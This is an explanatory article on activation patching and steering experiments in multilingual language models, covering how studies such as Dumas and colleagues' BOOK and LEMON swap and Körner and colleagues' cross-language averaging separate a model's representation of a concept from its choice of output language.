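# Activation patching experiments that separate concept content from output language in language models

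## Hidden states, patching and the question they are used to answer

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network's internal computation produce a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the intermediate values, and writes them into a second run on a different input. If the second output changes, the saved values carried information that the output depends on. Since 2024, researchers have used the technique on multilingual language models. Before such a model produces a word, it has to determine both the content and the language, and the experiments test whether each can be changed without changing the other.

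The question matters in practice because models sometimes reply in a language that the user neither used nor asked for, a fault known as language confusion. Also, if a model trained mostly on English uses it as an intermediate step when writing in every other language, English patterns of grammar or metaphor may appear in the output.

### From a prompt to the next word

The models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, a design that the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families share. Such a model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. To produce a longer text, the software picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

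The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. In the smallest Llama 2 model, this vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer outputs one vector of the same length for each token, called the token's hidden state. Because models differ in their number of layers, comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

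A layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state that came in. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at token position $i$ after layer $j$, then

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $f_j$ stands for everything the layer does. The hidden state at any depth is therefore a running sum: the token's original vector plus all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A vector with thousands of entries also has room for different kinds of information in different directions, so a single hidden state could in principle hold a meaning and a choice of language side by side without mixing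 them.

The formula also shows that the update at position $i$ depends only on that position and the ones before it. The layer's attention component consists of attention heads, which move information from the hidden state of one token into that of another. The rest of the layer, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each token gets a score, which is higher the better its vector lines up with the hidden state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To predict the token that follows the prompt, the model uses only the hidden state at the prompt's last token in this step. In a translation prompt, the word to translate and the name of the output language come earlier, so attention must move the relevant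 information about them to the last position by the last layer. Most of the experiments therefore intervene at that position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller technical introduction.

### English words in the middle layers

The patching work grew out of the observation that Llama 2 copes with Chinese, even though Chinese makes up only 0.13% of its training data and English makes up 89.70%. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested the common guess that the model does this by way of English. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the final one. This works at any layer because all hidden states have the same length, and it gives the words closest to the state at that depth.

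Their translation prompts list four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", followed by the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is 花, "flower". Other prompts ask the model to repeat a Chinese word or to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence (a cloze task). To tell Chinese from English by a single token, the researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They ran the same tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English counterparts.

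In the middle layers, the logit lens gives "flower" for the "fleur" prompt, although the prompt contains no English. The same happened across the translation and cloze prompts and in all three sizes of Llama 2. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it, and rose sharply in the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71. The pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B, which is from another developer, and in translation into Estonian, for which Llama 2 had little training data. The Chinese repetition task was an exception, with Chinese rising alongside English from the start. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the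 English stage shrinks when a language has its own whole-word tokens.

This has two possible explanations. Llama 2 may translate the French into English, arrive at the word "flower", and then convert that word into Chinese. Or the middle layers may contain no English word at all, and the hidden state there may represent the concept that "fleur", "flower" and 花 share, written FLOWER to distinguish it from any one word. In that case, training on so much English text would have left FLOWER closer to the English word than to the Chinese one in the model's vector space, and the logit lens, which can only return words, would return the nearest one.

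Wendler and colleagues lean towards the concept reading based on a measure they call token energy, which compares how closely a hidden state lines up with the vocabulary's vectors to how closely those vectors line up with one another. In the largest model, token energy stays at around 20% until layer 70, then climbs to about 30% as the output switches to Chinese. Most of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that have little effect on any word's score. This is consistent with the state representing more than a word, but it could still include an English word alongside other information.

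More logit-lens readings would not show which account is right, because "flower" should rank first in the middle layers whether the model is translating or FLOWER is merely close to English. The lens also misses anything in the hidden state that is orthogonal to the vocabulary's vectors, though later layers may well use it. And finding "flower" in a state is no evidence that later layers depend on it.

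Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that different readouts of the same hidden states disagree. They compared three: the logit lens, the tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction for each layer, and a statistical model that compares a state with clusters of states from texts in each language. The logit lens leaned most towards English, while the other two favoured the languages of the task. The tuned lens is also biased, because it is trained to match the final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because this training would tend to erase an English intermediate stage if there were one. Bayazit and colleagues also found a weaker English signal in Aya-23 and Apertus than in Llama 2, which is less multilingual. They conclude that they cannot tell from this comparison which readout comes closest to the model's actual computation,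 because there is no ground truth to check against.

### Copying a state, or adding to it

Patching gets around part of this problem because it changes the hidden state and leaves the verdict to the model's own later layers. It needs two prompts: a donor prompt $D$, from which the researcher copies a hidden state, and a receiving prompt $R$, into which the copy goes. The researcher

1. runs the model on the donor prompt and saves its hidden states;
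2. runs it on the receiving prompt up to layer $j$ and overwrites the hidden state at one position with the saved state from the same layer;
3. lets the remaining layers finish, and compares the output with what the receiving prompt gives when left alone.

As a formula, with $i$ the position in the receiving prompt and $i'$ the position in the donor prompt, the overwriting step is

$$h_i^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(D)$$

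Repeating the patch at each layer gives a curve of the effect against depth. The state is usually copied from the last position in one prompt to the last position in the other. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, note that this choice is also convenient because their prompts always end in the same piece of template, so the copied state goes into a position with the same role as the one it came from.

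A patch can only reveal something about the differences between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying states from "The Louvre is in" helps to locate where the model handles the landmark. Copying them from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt helps to locate where it stores the language, but not where it handles the landmark, because the landmark is the same in both prompts.

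A steering vector is a gentler intervention. Instead of overwriting the hidden state, the researcher adds a fixed direction $\delta$ to it:

$$h_i^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_i^{(j)}(R) + \alpha\,\delta^{(j)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $\delta$ as the difference between the average hidden state over many prompts of one kind and the average over many prompts of another kind. For output language, the two kinds might be prompts that lead the model to produce Chinese and prompts that lead it to produce Italian.

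Patching a hidden state and adding a vector to it support different conclusions. Patching overwrites the receiving state, so a change in the output may come from the information inserted or from the information removed. Adding a vector shifts the original state without replacing it. If adding the same vector turns Italian answers into Chinese ones for many different prompts, then a single direction is enough to change the language, and that direction cannot have supplied the content of any particular answer. Patching has the advantage of not requiring a guess about which direction matters, because it copies the whole state.

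### Four possible answers

To test concept and language together, the two prompts must differ in both. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) uses such a pair and finds that concept and language can vary separately. The donor prompt asks for a translation of BOOK from German into Italian, and the receiving prompt asks for a translation of LEMON from French into Chinese. Without patching, the donor prompt leads to "libro" and the receiving prompt to 柠檬. After a patch at the last position, four answers are of interest.

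| Answer | Concept | Output language | What the copied state changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 柠檬 | LEMON, from the receiving prompt | Chinese, from the receiving prompt | Neither |
| limone | LEMON, from the receiving prompt | Italian, from the donor prompt | The language only |
| 书 | BOOK, from the donor prompt | Chinese, from the receiving prompt | The concept only |
| libro | BOOK, from the donor prompt | Italian, from the donor prompt | Both |

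The outcome of patching is known in advance at both ends of the stack. Both prompts end in the same token, an opening quotation mark, so before the first layer the two hidden states at that position are identical and swapping them changes nothing. After the last layer, the patched hidden state alone determines the next token, so the answer has to be "libro". The layers in between are the informative ones. If patching at one of them produces "limone" or 书, the later layers have combined a language from one prompt with a concept from the other. At that depth, one of the two must have reached the last position in a form that still determines the output, while the other has not. "Limone" is an example of a language flip, a change of output language caused by an intervention.

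A direct jump from 柠檬 to "libro" would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model keeps concept and language tied together or only that both arrive at the same layer.

A mixed answer such as "limone" shows that the language of an answer can change separately from its content. But the model could still be storing the content at an earlier position as the French word "citron" and translating it into Italian. Testing whether the model stores LEMON in a form that belongs to no language requires a different experiment.

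### Readable, transferable, required

The claim that a layer "holds" the output language can mean at least three things, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them. The language is *readable* at a layer if a readout such as the logit lens detects it in the hidden states there. It is *transferable* if copying the hidden state into another prompt carries the language with it. It is *required* if removing it at that layer changes the language of the output. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish the last two in general terms. Copying a state in shows whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, disrupting it shows whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

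An invented example, adapted from their logic-gate illustrations, shows how this happens. Take one prompt with an instruction to reply in Chinese and another that names no language, which the model answers in English by default. One attention head in layer 12 and another in layer 14 each bring the instruction to the last position. Suppose first that either head is enough to produce Chinese. Copying the hidden state after layer 12 into the other prompt then makes the model write Chinese, so the language is transferable there. But deleting the instruction from that hidden state in the original prompt has no effect, because the head in layer 14 supplies it again, so the language is not required at layer 12.

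Now suppose that the model needs both heads. Copying the state after layer 12 has no effect, because the head in layer 14 has no request to pass on in the receiving prompt. Deleting the request after layer 12, however, makes the model revert to English on the original prompt. The language information at layer 12 is now required but not transferable. In either case, the logit lens might show no trace of Chinese at that depth if the heads write in directions far from the vocabulary's vectors.

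Real models have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables another head and then perform part of its function. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A small change after removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component was unimportant.

Patching a hidden state may also fail to change the output language even when that language can be read from the state. Qian and Scherrer examined Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, on closely related output languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. They used a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary of directions, or features, that represents each hidden state using only a few of them. At layers 24 and 25, fifty features accounted for 91 to 95% of the difference between the average states for the two languages, so the language was clearly readable.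 Yet copying the entire hidden state at the last position moved the output into the donor's language in only 6 to 7% of cases, against 0 to 3% with no intervention. Qian and Scherrer do not take such a null result to mean that the model lacks the signal, since the signal may be at other token positions or may only shift when several layers are changed at once.

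## Swapping the last hidden state between two translation prompts

The BOOK and LEMON pair comes from an experiment on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) first presented it at a workshop as *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, and Dumas and colleagues published an extended version at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They wanted to know at which layers the output language and the concept each reach the last position of a translation prompt, and whether the model can combine a language from one prompt with a concept from another.

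### Prompts and scoring

The prompts follow the format of Wendler and colleagues and are five-shot, with five solved examples before the word to translate. They contain no instruction, so only the examples and the language labels indicate that the task is translation and which language to translate into.

As in the BOOK and LEMON example, every donor prompt translates from German into Italian and every receiving prompt from French into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues made 200 such pairs from 41 donor concepts and 38 receiving concepts. Many pairs therefore share a concept, so the 95% confidence intervals, computed over the 200 pairs, are probably somewhat too narrow.

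The score is based on next-token probabilities, so each word is represented by its first token. For "nuage", the French word for "cloud", Llama 2's first token is "nu". The researchers scored a concept in a given language by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its words in that language. For SHOP in French, these words include "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". They took the synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary organised by meaning, whereas Wendler and colleagues had used translations from GPT-4. They also made sure that the answers they compared shared no tokens.

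The scoring is lenient. According to the notes in *llm-lang-agnostic* (Butanium, 2024), the experiment's code repository, the word lists start from a single-word translation and include the words in each language for every sense BabelNet gives it. If a word has two unrelated meanings, translations of both count as correct. This may raise the probabilities a little, but it doesn't explain why an answer would switch at one layer and not at another.

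Dumas and colleagues tested simple words and left out concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

### From 柠檬 to "limone" to "libro"

The researchers patched the last position at one layer at a time and recorded the probabilities of the four possible answers. They number the layers from 0 to 31.

When the researchers patched any layer up to 11, the model still output 柠檬 (LEMON in Chinese). Patching layers 12 to about 16 produced "limone" (LEMON in Italian), and patching later layers produced "libro" (BOOK in Italian). 书 (BOOK in Chinese) did not appear at any layer. The researchers also tracked the English words for both concepts, but neither was the top output in any of the three ranges.

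Dumas and colleagues put the start of the "libro" range at layer 16 in their list of results and at layer 17 in the caption to their diagram. The discrepancy matters little because the change is gradual. They estimate that information about the concept enters the last position over layers 16 to 20. As a fraction of the model's depth, the language switches at about 0.4 and the concept just after the middle.

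The patch replaces only the hidden state at the last position. The French and Chinese examples and the word "citron" remain at the earlier positions of the receiving prompt, where the later layers can still draw on them through attention.

If the patch comes after layer 8, the answer is 柠檬, although the last position now holds a state from a prompt about BOOK and Italian. The layers from 9 onwards must therefore have taken both Chinese and LEMON from the receiving prompt. If the patch comes after layer 13, the answer is "limone", although the receiving prompt still contains five Chinese examples. The later layers either no longer take the output language from those examples or take too little to override the copied state. They must still use "citron", because the donor prompt contains no lemon. After a patch at layer 20, "citron" no longer affects the answer either, and the copied state determines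 both the concept and the language.

The output language therefore settles at the last position about four layers before the concept does. Each switch marks the depth at which the copied information starts to prevail over what the receiving prompt still supplies. The donor's state could contain traces of Italian before layer 12 that the later layers overwrite with Chinese. The experiment shows the layer from which the language can be transferred, which need not be the first layer at which it can be read.

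To explain the language switch, Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model might compute a function vector from the examples. This vector carries the task and can trigger it in another prompt. A patch at layer 12 would then replace the receiving prompt's vector for answering in Chinese with the donor's vector for answering in Italian. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes how researchers build such a vector for translation. They use activation patching to select a small set of attention heads, average each head's output over many prompts for the same task, and add the averages.

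### Why BOOK never comes out in Chinese

The model would answer 书 only if the copied state contained BOOK but no output language yet, so that the later layers could take Chinese from the receiving prompt. No layer of Llama 2 7B meets this condition on these prompts. Italian enters the donor's state several layers before BOOK, so copying the whole state once BOOK is present copies both. If the concept came first, the same experiment would produce 书 and never "limone". The order can differ with the task, and researchers have found a different one in prompts about facts.

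The missing answer therefore results from the timing and from copying the entire state. It doesn't show that the model cannot express a transplanted concept in the language of the receiving prompt. The model did so when Dumas and colleagues patched at the word to be translated instead of at the last position.

Copying only part of the hidden state at the last position can also make the model output the source prompt's concept in the target prompt's language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of prompts but copied only the outputs of selected attention heads. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so this replaces a few of the contributions to the hidden state and leaves the others unchanged.

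Feucht and colleagues selected the heads on a different task, in which the model repeats a string of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing". They copied the output of one head at a time, at the position just before the word, into a prompt where the word had not occurred earlier. If this made the word's second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word and not just the next token. They call these heads concept induction heads.

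They then took the heads with the highest scores and copied their outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, again in Llama 2 7B. The model expressed the donor prompt's concept in Chinese, so a donor prompt about "child" produced the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they copied the outputs of about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. They repeated the intervention for every new token and scored up to ten tokens of generated text, so the result does not depend on first tokens alone.

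Copying function vector heads, whose outputs promote the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, had the opposite effect. When Feucht and colleagues copied these heads from French-to-English prompts into German-to-Russian prompts, the output language changed to English and the concept stayed the same. This fits the suggestion that a function vector sets the output language in the experiment with BOOK and LEMON.

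The two sets of heads partly overlap. In both Llama models tested, the head that scored highest for copying concepts also scored highest as a function vector head, and the two scores had a weak positive correlation across all heads. But the sets differ enough that researchers can move the concept without the language, which they could not do by copying the full state at this position.

*Translation Heads* (2026) extends the search for such heads from single words to sentences, in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. For each intact prompt, the researchers make two corrupted versions, one to isolate the output language and one to isolate the translation itself.

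### Checks with other prompts

The switch to "libro" leaves some doubt about when BOOK reaches the last position. The donor's state might contain BOOK well before layer 16, with the later layers reading "citron" and replacing BOOK. To test this, Dumas and colleagues copied the donor's last hidden state into a prompt unrelated to translation, consisting of the lines "king king", "1135 1135" and "hello hello", followed by a question mark. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is at the last position, where the copied state goes. This method is called the patchscope lens.

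In 38 such tests, the model could produce the donor's concept in Italian from layer 16 onwards, as in the main experiment. The repetition prompt contains no competing concept, so competition from LEMON cannot explain why BOOK does not appear earlier. BOOK could still be present in earlier layers in a form that the repetition prompt does not bring out, but the simpler explanation is that the hidden state does not yet contain it.

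A separate set of tests examined the early layers, where patching has no effect. The researchers kept the French-to-Chinese receiving prompt and made the donor prompt less and less like a translation task. In one version, they kept the format but filled it with random words in random languages, so the prompt had no implied output language or correct answer. For example, they paired the German word for CAT with the Italian word for DOG, and the Japanese word for OWL with the Hindi word for SUN. They then measured how likely the model was to produce the receiving prompt's own answer.

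| Donor prompt | Effect on the receiving prompt's answer, LEMON in Chinese |
| --- | --- |
| Usual format, random words and languages | No drop when patching layers 0–11 |
| Only the label "B:" and an opening quotation mark | Drop from layer 4 onwards |
| Random words, with @ in place of quotation marks | Drop in the earliest layers, little effect in layers 5–11 |
| The @ version with its characters shuffled | Very low probability, though not zero |

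Dumas and colleagues conclude from the test with random words that the hidden state at the last position contains no information about the task until layer 11. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, that the model does not need the information there until then, since later layers could restore what the patch removed.

The other versions suggest that in the early layers, the hidden state at first mainly represents the symbol itself, so one quotation mark can replace another but @ cannot. The researchers infer that from about layer 4, the state also records what the symbol means in this prompt, which is that a translated word comes next. The state from a quotation mark with no examples before it lacks this information, so patching it in harms the answer. By layer 5, @ and the quotation mark seem to be interchangeable markers of where the answer goes. When the researchers destroyed the format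 by shuffling the characters, the copied state no longer contained such a marker, and the model rarely gave the right answer.

This also limits what the results for the first range of layers show in the main experiment. Patching up to layer 11 leaves the answer unchanged partly because the donor and receiving prompts share a template. If the donor prompt had a different format, patching these layers could change the answer for reasons unrelated to language or concept.

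### How far the pattern recurs

Dumas and colleagues repeated the swap in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the 80-layer Llama 2 70B. In the workshop version, they wrote that these models "display the same behaviour", but they qualified this in their appendix. In Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen, the probability of "limone" has a smaller peak between the two other answers than it does in Llama 2 7B. They take this as a hint that these three models determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

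Alternatively, the switches may occur at different layers for different word pairs. Averaging over 200 pairs would then lower the peak, even if each pair has a clear "limone" stage. The averages alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, the clean sequence of three answers is best established for Llama 2, and the gap between language and concept in the other three models may be short.

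Sándor (2025) independently replicated the swap on Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models*, a student project at ELTE university in Budapest, using 123 concepts in 13 languages. The donor prompts were again for German-to-Italian translation, but the receiving prompts were for French-to-Russian translation. Over 200 samples, the same three stages appeared: the receiving prompt's answer, then its concept in Italian, then the donor's answer. The project has not been peer-reviewed, but it shows that the sequence does not depend on Chinese, whose script might have made it a special case.

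Sándor also points out that when a researcher copies whole states, a second patch at the last position erases the first, so they cannot insert a language at one layer and a concept at a later one. Adding vectors avoids this problem. Sándor used averages over many prompts as vectors for languages and concepts, and changed both in a single run.

All the models in these swaps date from 2023 or 2024, and the task is always to translate a single word after a few examples.

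### Two explanations that remain

The "limone" answers leave open how the model represents the concept. Dumas and colleagues describe two accounts that would both produce the pattern.

On the first account, concept and language are independent. The model works out from the examples that the answer should be in Chinese, identifies LEMON, and in its last layers finds the Chinese word for LEMON. The researchers give an example of what such a representation could look like. If $z_{C,\ell}$ represents concept $C$ in language $\ell$, then

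$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell, \qquad z_C \in U, \quad z_\ell \in U^{\perp}$$

where $U$ is a subspace of the model's vector space and $U^{\perp}$ contains all directions at right angles to it. Changing $z_\ell$ then changes the language and leaves the concept untouched, and changing $z_C$ does the reverse. When Sándor looked for subspaces of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for concepts and languages did not line up with any clear ones. With so few samples, that is weak evidence against them, and concept and language could also be independent in a less tidy way than the formula requires.

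On the alternative account, a concept is always tied to a language. The model still determines the output language first. It then identifies the input language, forms a specifically French version of LEMON, and applies a procedure for translating French into Chinese. For 13 languages, such a model needs 156 procedures, one for each combination of input and output language, whereas a model with language-independent concepts needs only 13, one for each output language.

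Both accounts predict "limone" after a patch at layer 12. If concepts are independent of language, the copied state specifies Italian as the output language, the later layers obtain LEMON from "citron", and the model looks up the Italian word. If concepts are bound to languages, the later layers obtain the French version of LEMON and apply the procedure for translating French into Italian.

The result does constrain the bound-concept account. If the donor prompt's state at layer 12 carried the complete task of translating German into Italian, the model would be applying that task to a French word. Since it answers correctly, the copied state probably specifies only the output language, and the model identifies the input language from the receiving prompt. Dumas and colleagues' version of the account already assumes this, so it is consistent with the result. To test whether concepts are bound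 to a language or independent of it, they averaged the hidden states for one concept over several languages, which should preserve an independent concept but blur a bound one.

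## Averaging one concept over several languages

To average a concept over languages, researchers first need a hidden state that contains the concept without determining the output language. The last position of a translation prompt is unsuitable because the output language, such as Italian, is represented there in earlier layers than the concept, such as BOOK, so a state that contains the concept also contains the language. Dumas and colleagues therefore moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated.

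### Patching at the word itself

The researchers used the same languages as in the first swap, but this time they cut off the donor prompt right after the German word "Buch" and saved the hidden states at its last token. The cut doesn't change those states, because they never depend on later tokens. The researchers then used the saved states to replace those at the last token of "citron" in the receiving prompt.

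The researchers also patched more than one layer at a time. If $p$ is the position of the word's last token in the receiving prompt, $p'$ the matching position in the donor prompt and $L$ the last layer, the intervention is

$$h_{p}^{(k)}(R) \leftarrow h_{p'}^{(k)}(D) \qquad \text{for every } k = j, j+1, \ldots, L$$

The concept moves to the last position over several layers. If the researchers overwrote that position at only one layer, information about LEMON could return to it later, for example from earlier tokens of the same word. They therefore overwrite it at all later layers too, so an attention head that reads from this position always receives the donor's state.

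When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, Llama 2 7B answered 书 (BOOK in Chinese), the one answer that never appeared in the first swap. When the patch started at layer 16 or later, the model answered 柠檬 (LEMON in Chinese), because the last position had already received LEMON. This matches the timing in the first swap.

The hidden state at "Buch" comes after five examples with Italian answers, so it may contain some information about Italian. Any such information is too weak to override the Chinese examples in the receiving prompt, so researchers can copy the whole state at this position and change only the concept.

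The model should answer 书 whether the concept is independent of language or bound to one, so the result doesn't show which account is right, and Dumas and colleagues did not expect it to. Any other answer would have counted against both accounts.

### Five languages at once

To distinguish between the accounts, the researchers ran five donor prompts for the same concept, each with a different input language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and a different output language (Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean). For BOOK, the saved states would come from "Buch", "boek", "书", "libro" and "книга". The researchers averaged the five states at each layer and patched the averages into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

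Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a part $z_{\ell_i}$ for the input language. The average is then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged because it is the same in all five states. The language part becomes a blend of the five languages, which should do little harm because the receiving prompt determines the output language.

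If concepts are bound to languages, the five states have no common part for averaging to preserve. German BOOK and Russian BOOK would be different vectors, and their average need not represent anything. The model would also need a translation procedure specific to one input language, but the average combines five. Dumas and colleagues therefore reasoned that, under this account, averaging would cause interference and lower the probability of 书.

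Averaging over five language pairs gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than using the single German donor did, again for patches starting at layers 0 to 15. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote among the languages and conclude that Llama 2 uses language-independent concepts.

### What the gain does and does not exclude

The improvement from averaging depends on combining different languages. Averaging could also have helped by reducing other noise, such as irrelevant traces that the five examples in each donor prompt might leave in the state. To test this, the researchers averaged over five sets of examples while keeping the concept and the language pair fixed, always from German into Italian, and found no gain.

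The gain also casts doubt on the simple formula. If every state were exactly a concept plus a language, the German donor alone would supply the complete concept, and averaging could help only by weakening a German component that interfered with the answer. The gain may also occur because the concept part varies somewhat between languages. Dumas and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may map the word onto the right concept more successfully in some languages than in others, and that an average over languages benefits from the successes.

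This possibility can be written as a third term, a remainder $r_{C,\ell}$ that is specific to one concept in one language:

$$h_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + r_{C,\ell}$$

For "Buch", the remainder would be whatever distinguishes its representation from that of "boek" beyond the fact that one is German and the other Dutch. A short calculation, which Dumas and colleagues do not make, shows what averaging does to it. If the five remainders are independent, vary around zero and have a typical size $s$, their average has a typical size of

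$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45\,s$$

Averaging thus shrinks the remainder to about 45% of its size and leaves the concept part unchanged. If the remainder were as large as the concept part and at right angles to it, a single state would have a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.71 with the pure concept, ignoring the language part. The average of five states would have a similarity of 0.91.

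A model with heavily language-specific concepts could therefore also translate better from the average. The control with a fixed language pair is also consistent with this explanation, because the remainder for "Buch" would be much the same in every German prompt and not average out. The remainders are probably not fully independent for related languages such as German and Dutch, but even with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, averaging would shrink them to 66% of their size.

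The experiment is good evidence against the strict version of the bound-concept account, which says that the states for one concept in different languages have nothing usable in common. These states share a part that the later layers can turn into a Chinese word. How much of an ordinary, unaveraged state consists of this shared part remains open. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways.

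### Removing the output language from the donors

The choice of languages leaves another gap in the evidence. Chinese is both the output language of the receiving prompt and the input language of one donor prompt, so one of the five averaged states comes from 书. Even if concepts were bound to languages, the model might copy the Chinese version of BOOK from the mixture. Copying could also be easier than translating from German, which would explain the gain.

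The additional translation controls in the appendix to Dumas and colleagues' paper use the same five input languages, so they have the same overlap. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They removed this overlap by excluding English and both languages of the receiving prompt from the donors. For a receiving prompt from French into English, this left Spanish, Mandarin, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese, and they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of these languages.

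Körner and colleagues also used more varied concepts and a stricter score. Their 256 pairs of donor and receiving concepts contain 398 different nouns, all translated by humans. The model had to produce the whole word, whereas Dumas and colleagues had scored only its first token. They considered adding synonyms from BabelNet, as Dumas and colleagues had, but found the lists too broad. For example, the list for "acid" included many street names for LSD.

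The baseline is the model's accuracy at translating the donor's concept without any patch. For a patch of MILL into an Estonian-to-Russian translation prompt, this is its accuracy at translating the Estonian word for "mill" into Russian. For most language pairs, the patched model was about as accurate as this baseline or more accurate. The gains were largest for English output, smaller for Mandarin and smallest for Russian.

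The exclusion is incomplete for Mandarin because Cantonese remained among the donors and the two languages share many written words. But the gains were largest when the output language was English, and no donor prompt contained English in that case, so copying a word already in the output language cannot explain them.

Körner and colleagues also tried a donor prompt in which the model copies an English word. With Russian or Mandarin as the output language, the average over languages other than English did at least as well as this English donor. So English was not a better source of concepts for these two languages. The shared representations might still lie closer to English than to other languages, a claim that researchers have tested with steering vectors.

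Native speakers then reviewed the model's answers and found where some of the gains came from. The French word "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without a patch and as "attorney", the dataset's answer, with the averaged state. For the Spanish "mañana", the patch changed "morning" to "tomorrow". Averaging over many languages weakens a second meaning that only some of the words have and leaves the dominant one. In other cases, the patch stopped the model from copying a word that looks the same in both languages. For example, it changed the translation of the French "tour" from "tour" to "tower".

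A higher score after averaging therefore does not always mean better translation. These examples also illustrate what a language-specific remainder might contain. The state for "avocat" could include traces of AVOCADO that the states for most other languages' words for "attorney" lack.

The shared representation was less reliable for rare words. For the least frequent concepts, patching into French-to-English and Spanish-to-English prompts caused more errors than ordinary translation. Overall, though, the answers were more often partly right than completely wrong. Some named a broader category, such as "drink" for "liquor", and others a related thing, such as "dress" for "skirt". The averaged state can evidently keep the general meaning while losing the exact concept.

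Körner and colleagues ran the experiment on 26 checkpoints, copies of EuroLLM saved at different points in its training. If the model first learned separate concepts for each language and merged them later, the English donor should have worked well long before the average did. At the beginning of training, the English donor did work better than the average when the output was English, but the difference was small. The researchers conclude that shared concepts emerge early in training.

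The results were similar in Apertus 8B, which is highly multilingual, and weaker in OLMo-2 7B, whose developers trained it on English text that probably included other languages by accident. In OLMo-2, the English donor generally worked better than the average, especially early on. This suggests that the amount of multilingual training text affects how well a model's concepts carry over between languages.

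### Writing a definition from an averaged state

A translation prompt tests only whether the model can find one word for an averaged concept. Dumas and colleagues also had models describe the concept at greater length. Their prompt lists words with short definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ends with a new word for the model to define. At the last token of that word, they replaced the hidden states at all layers with the average states for a different concept. The averaged states came from translation prompts in one version and from definition prompts in another.

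They scored each generated definition using a separate model that turns texts into vectors, with similar meanings close together. The score was the similarity between the definition's vector and the average vector of BabelNet's definitions for the donor's concept. They scored four other texts the same way for comparison.

| Comparison | Text that the researchers scored |
| --- | --- |
| Ground truth | A random BabelNet definition of the concept |
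| Prompting | The model's definition when the prompt contains the word in the usual way |
| Word patching | The model's definition when the prompt contains a foreign word for the concept |
| Repeat word | The word itself, with no definition |

They also measured how similar each text was to the definitions of other concepts, to show what a poor match would score.

In Llama 2 7B, the definitions from patched states were about as good as those from ordinary prompting, or better. States averaged over several languages did slightly better than states from one language. States from translation prompts and definition prompts worked about equally well, so the model seems to represent a word's concept similarly in both tasks.

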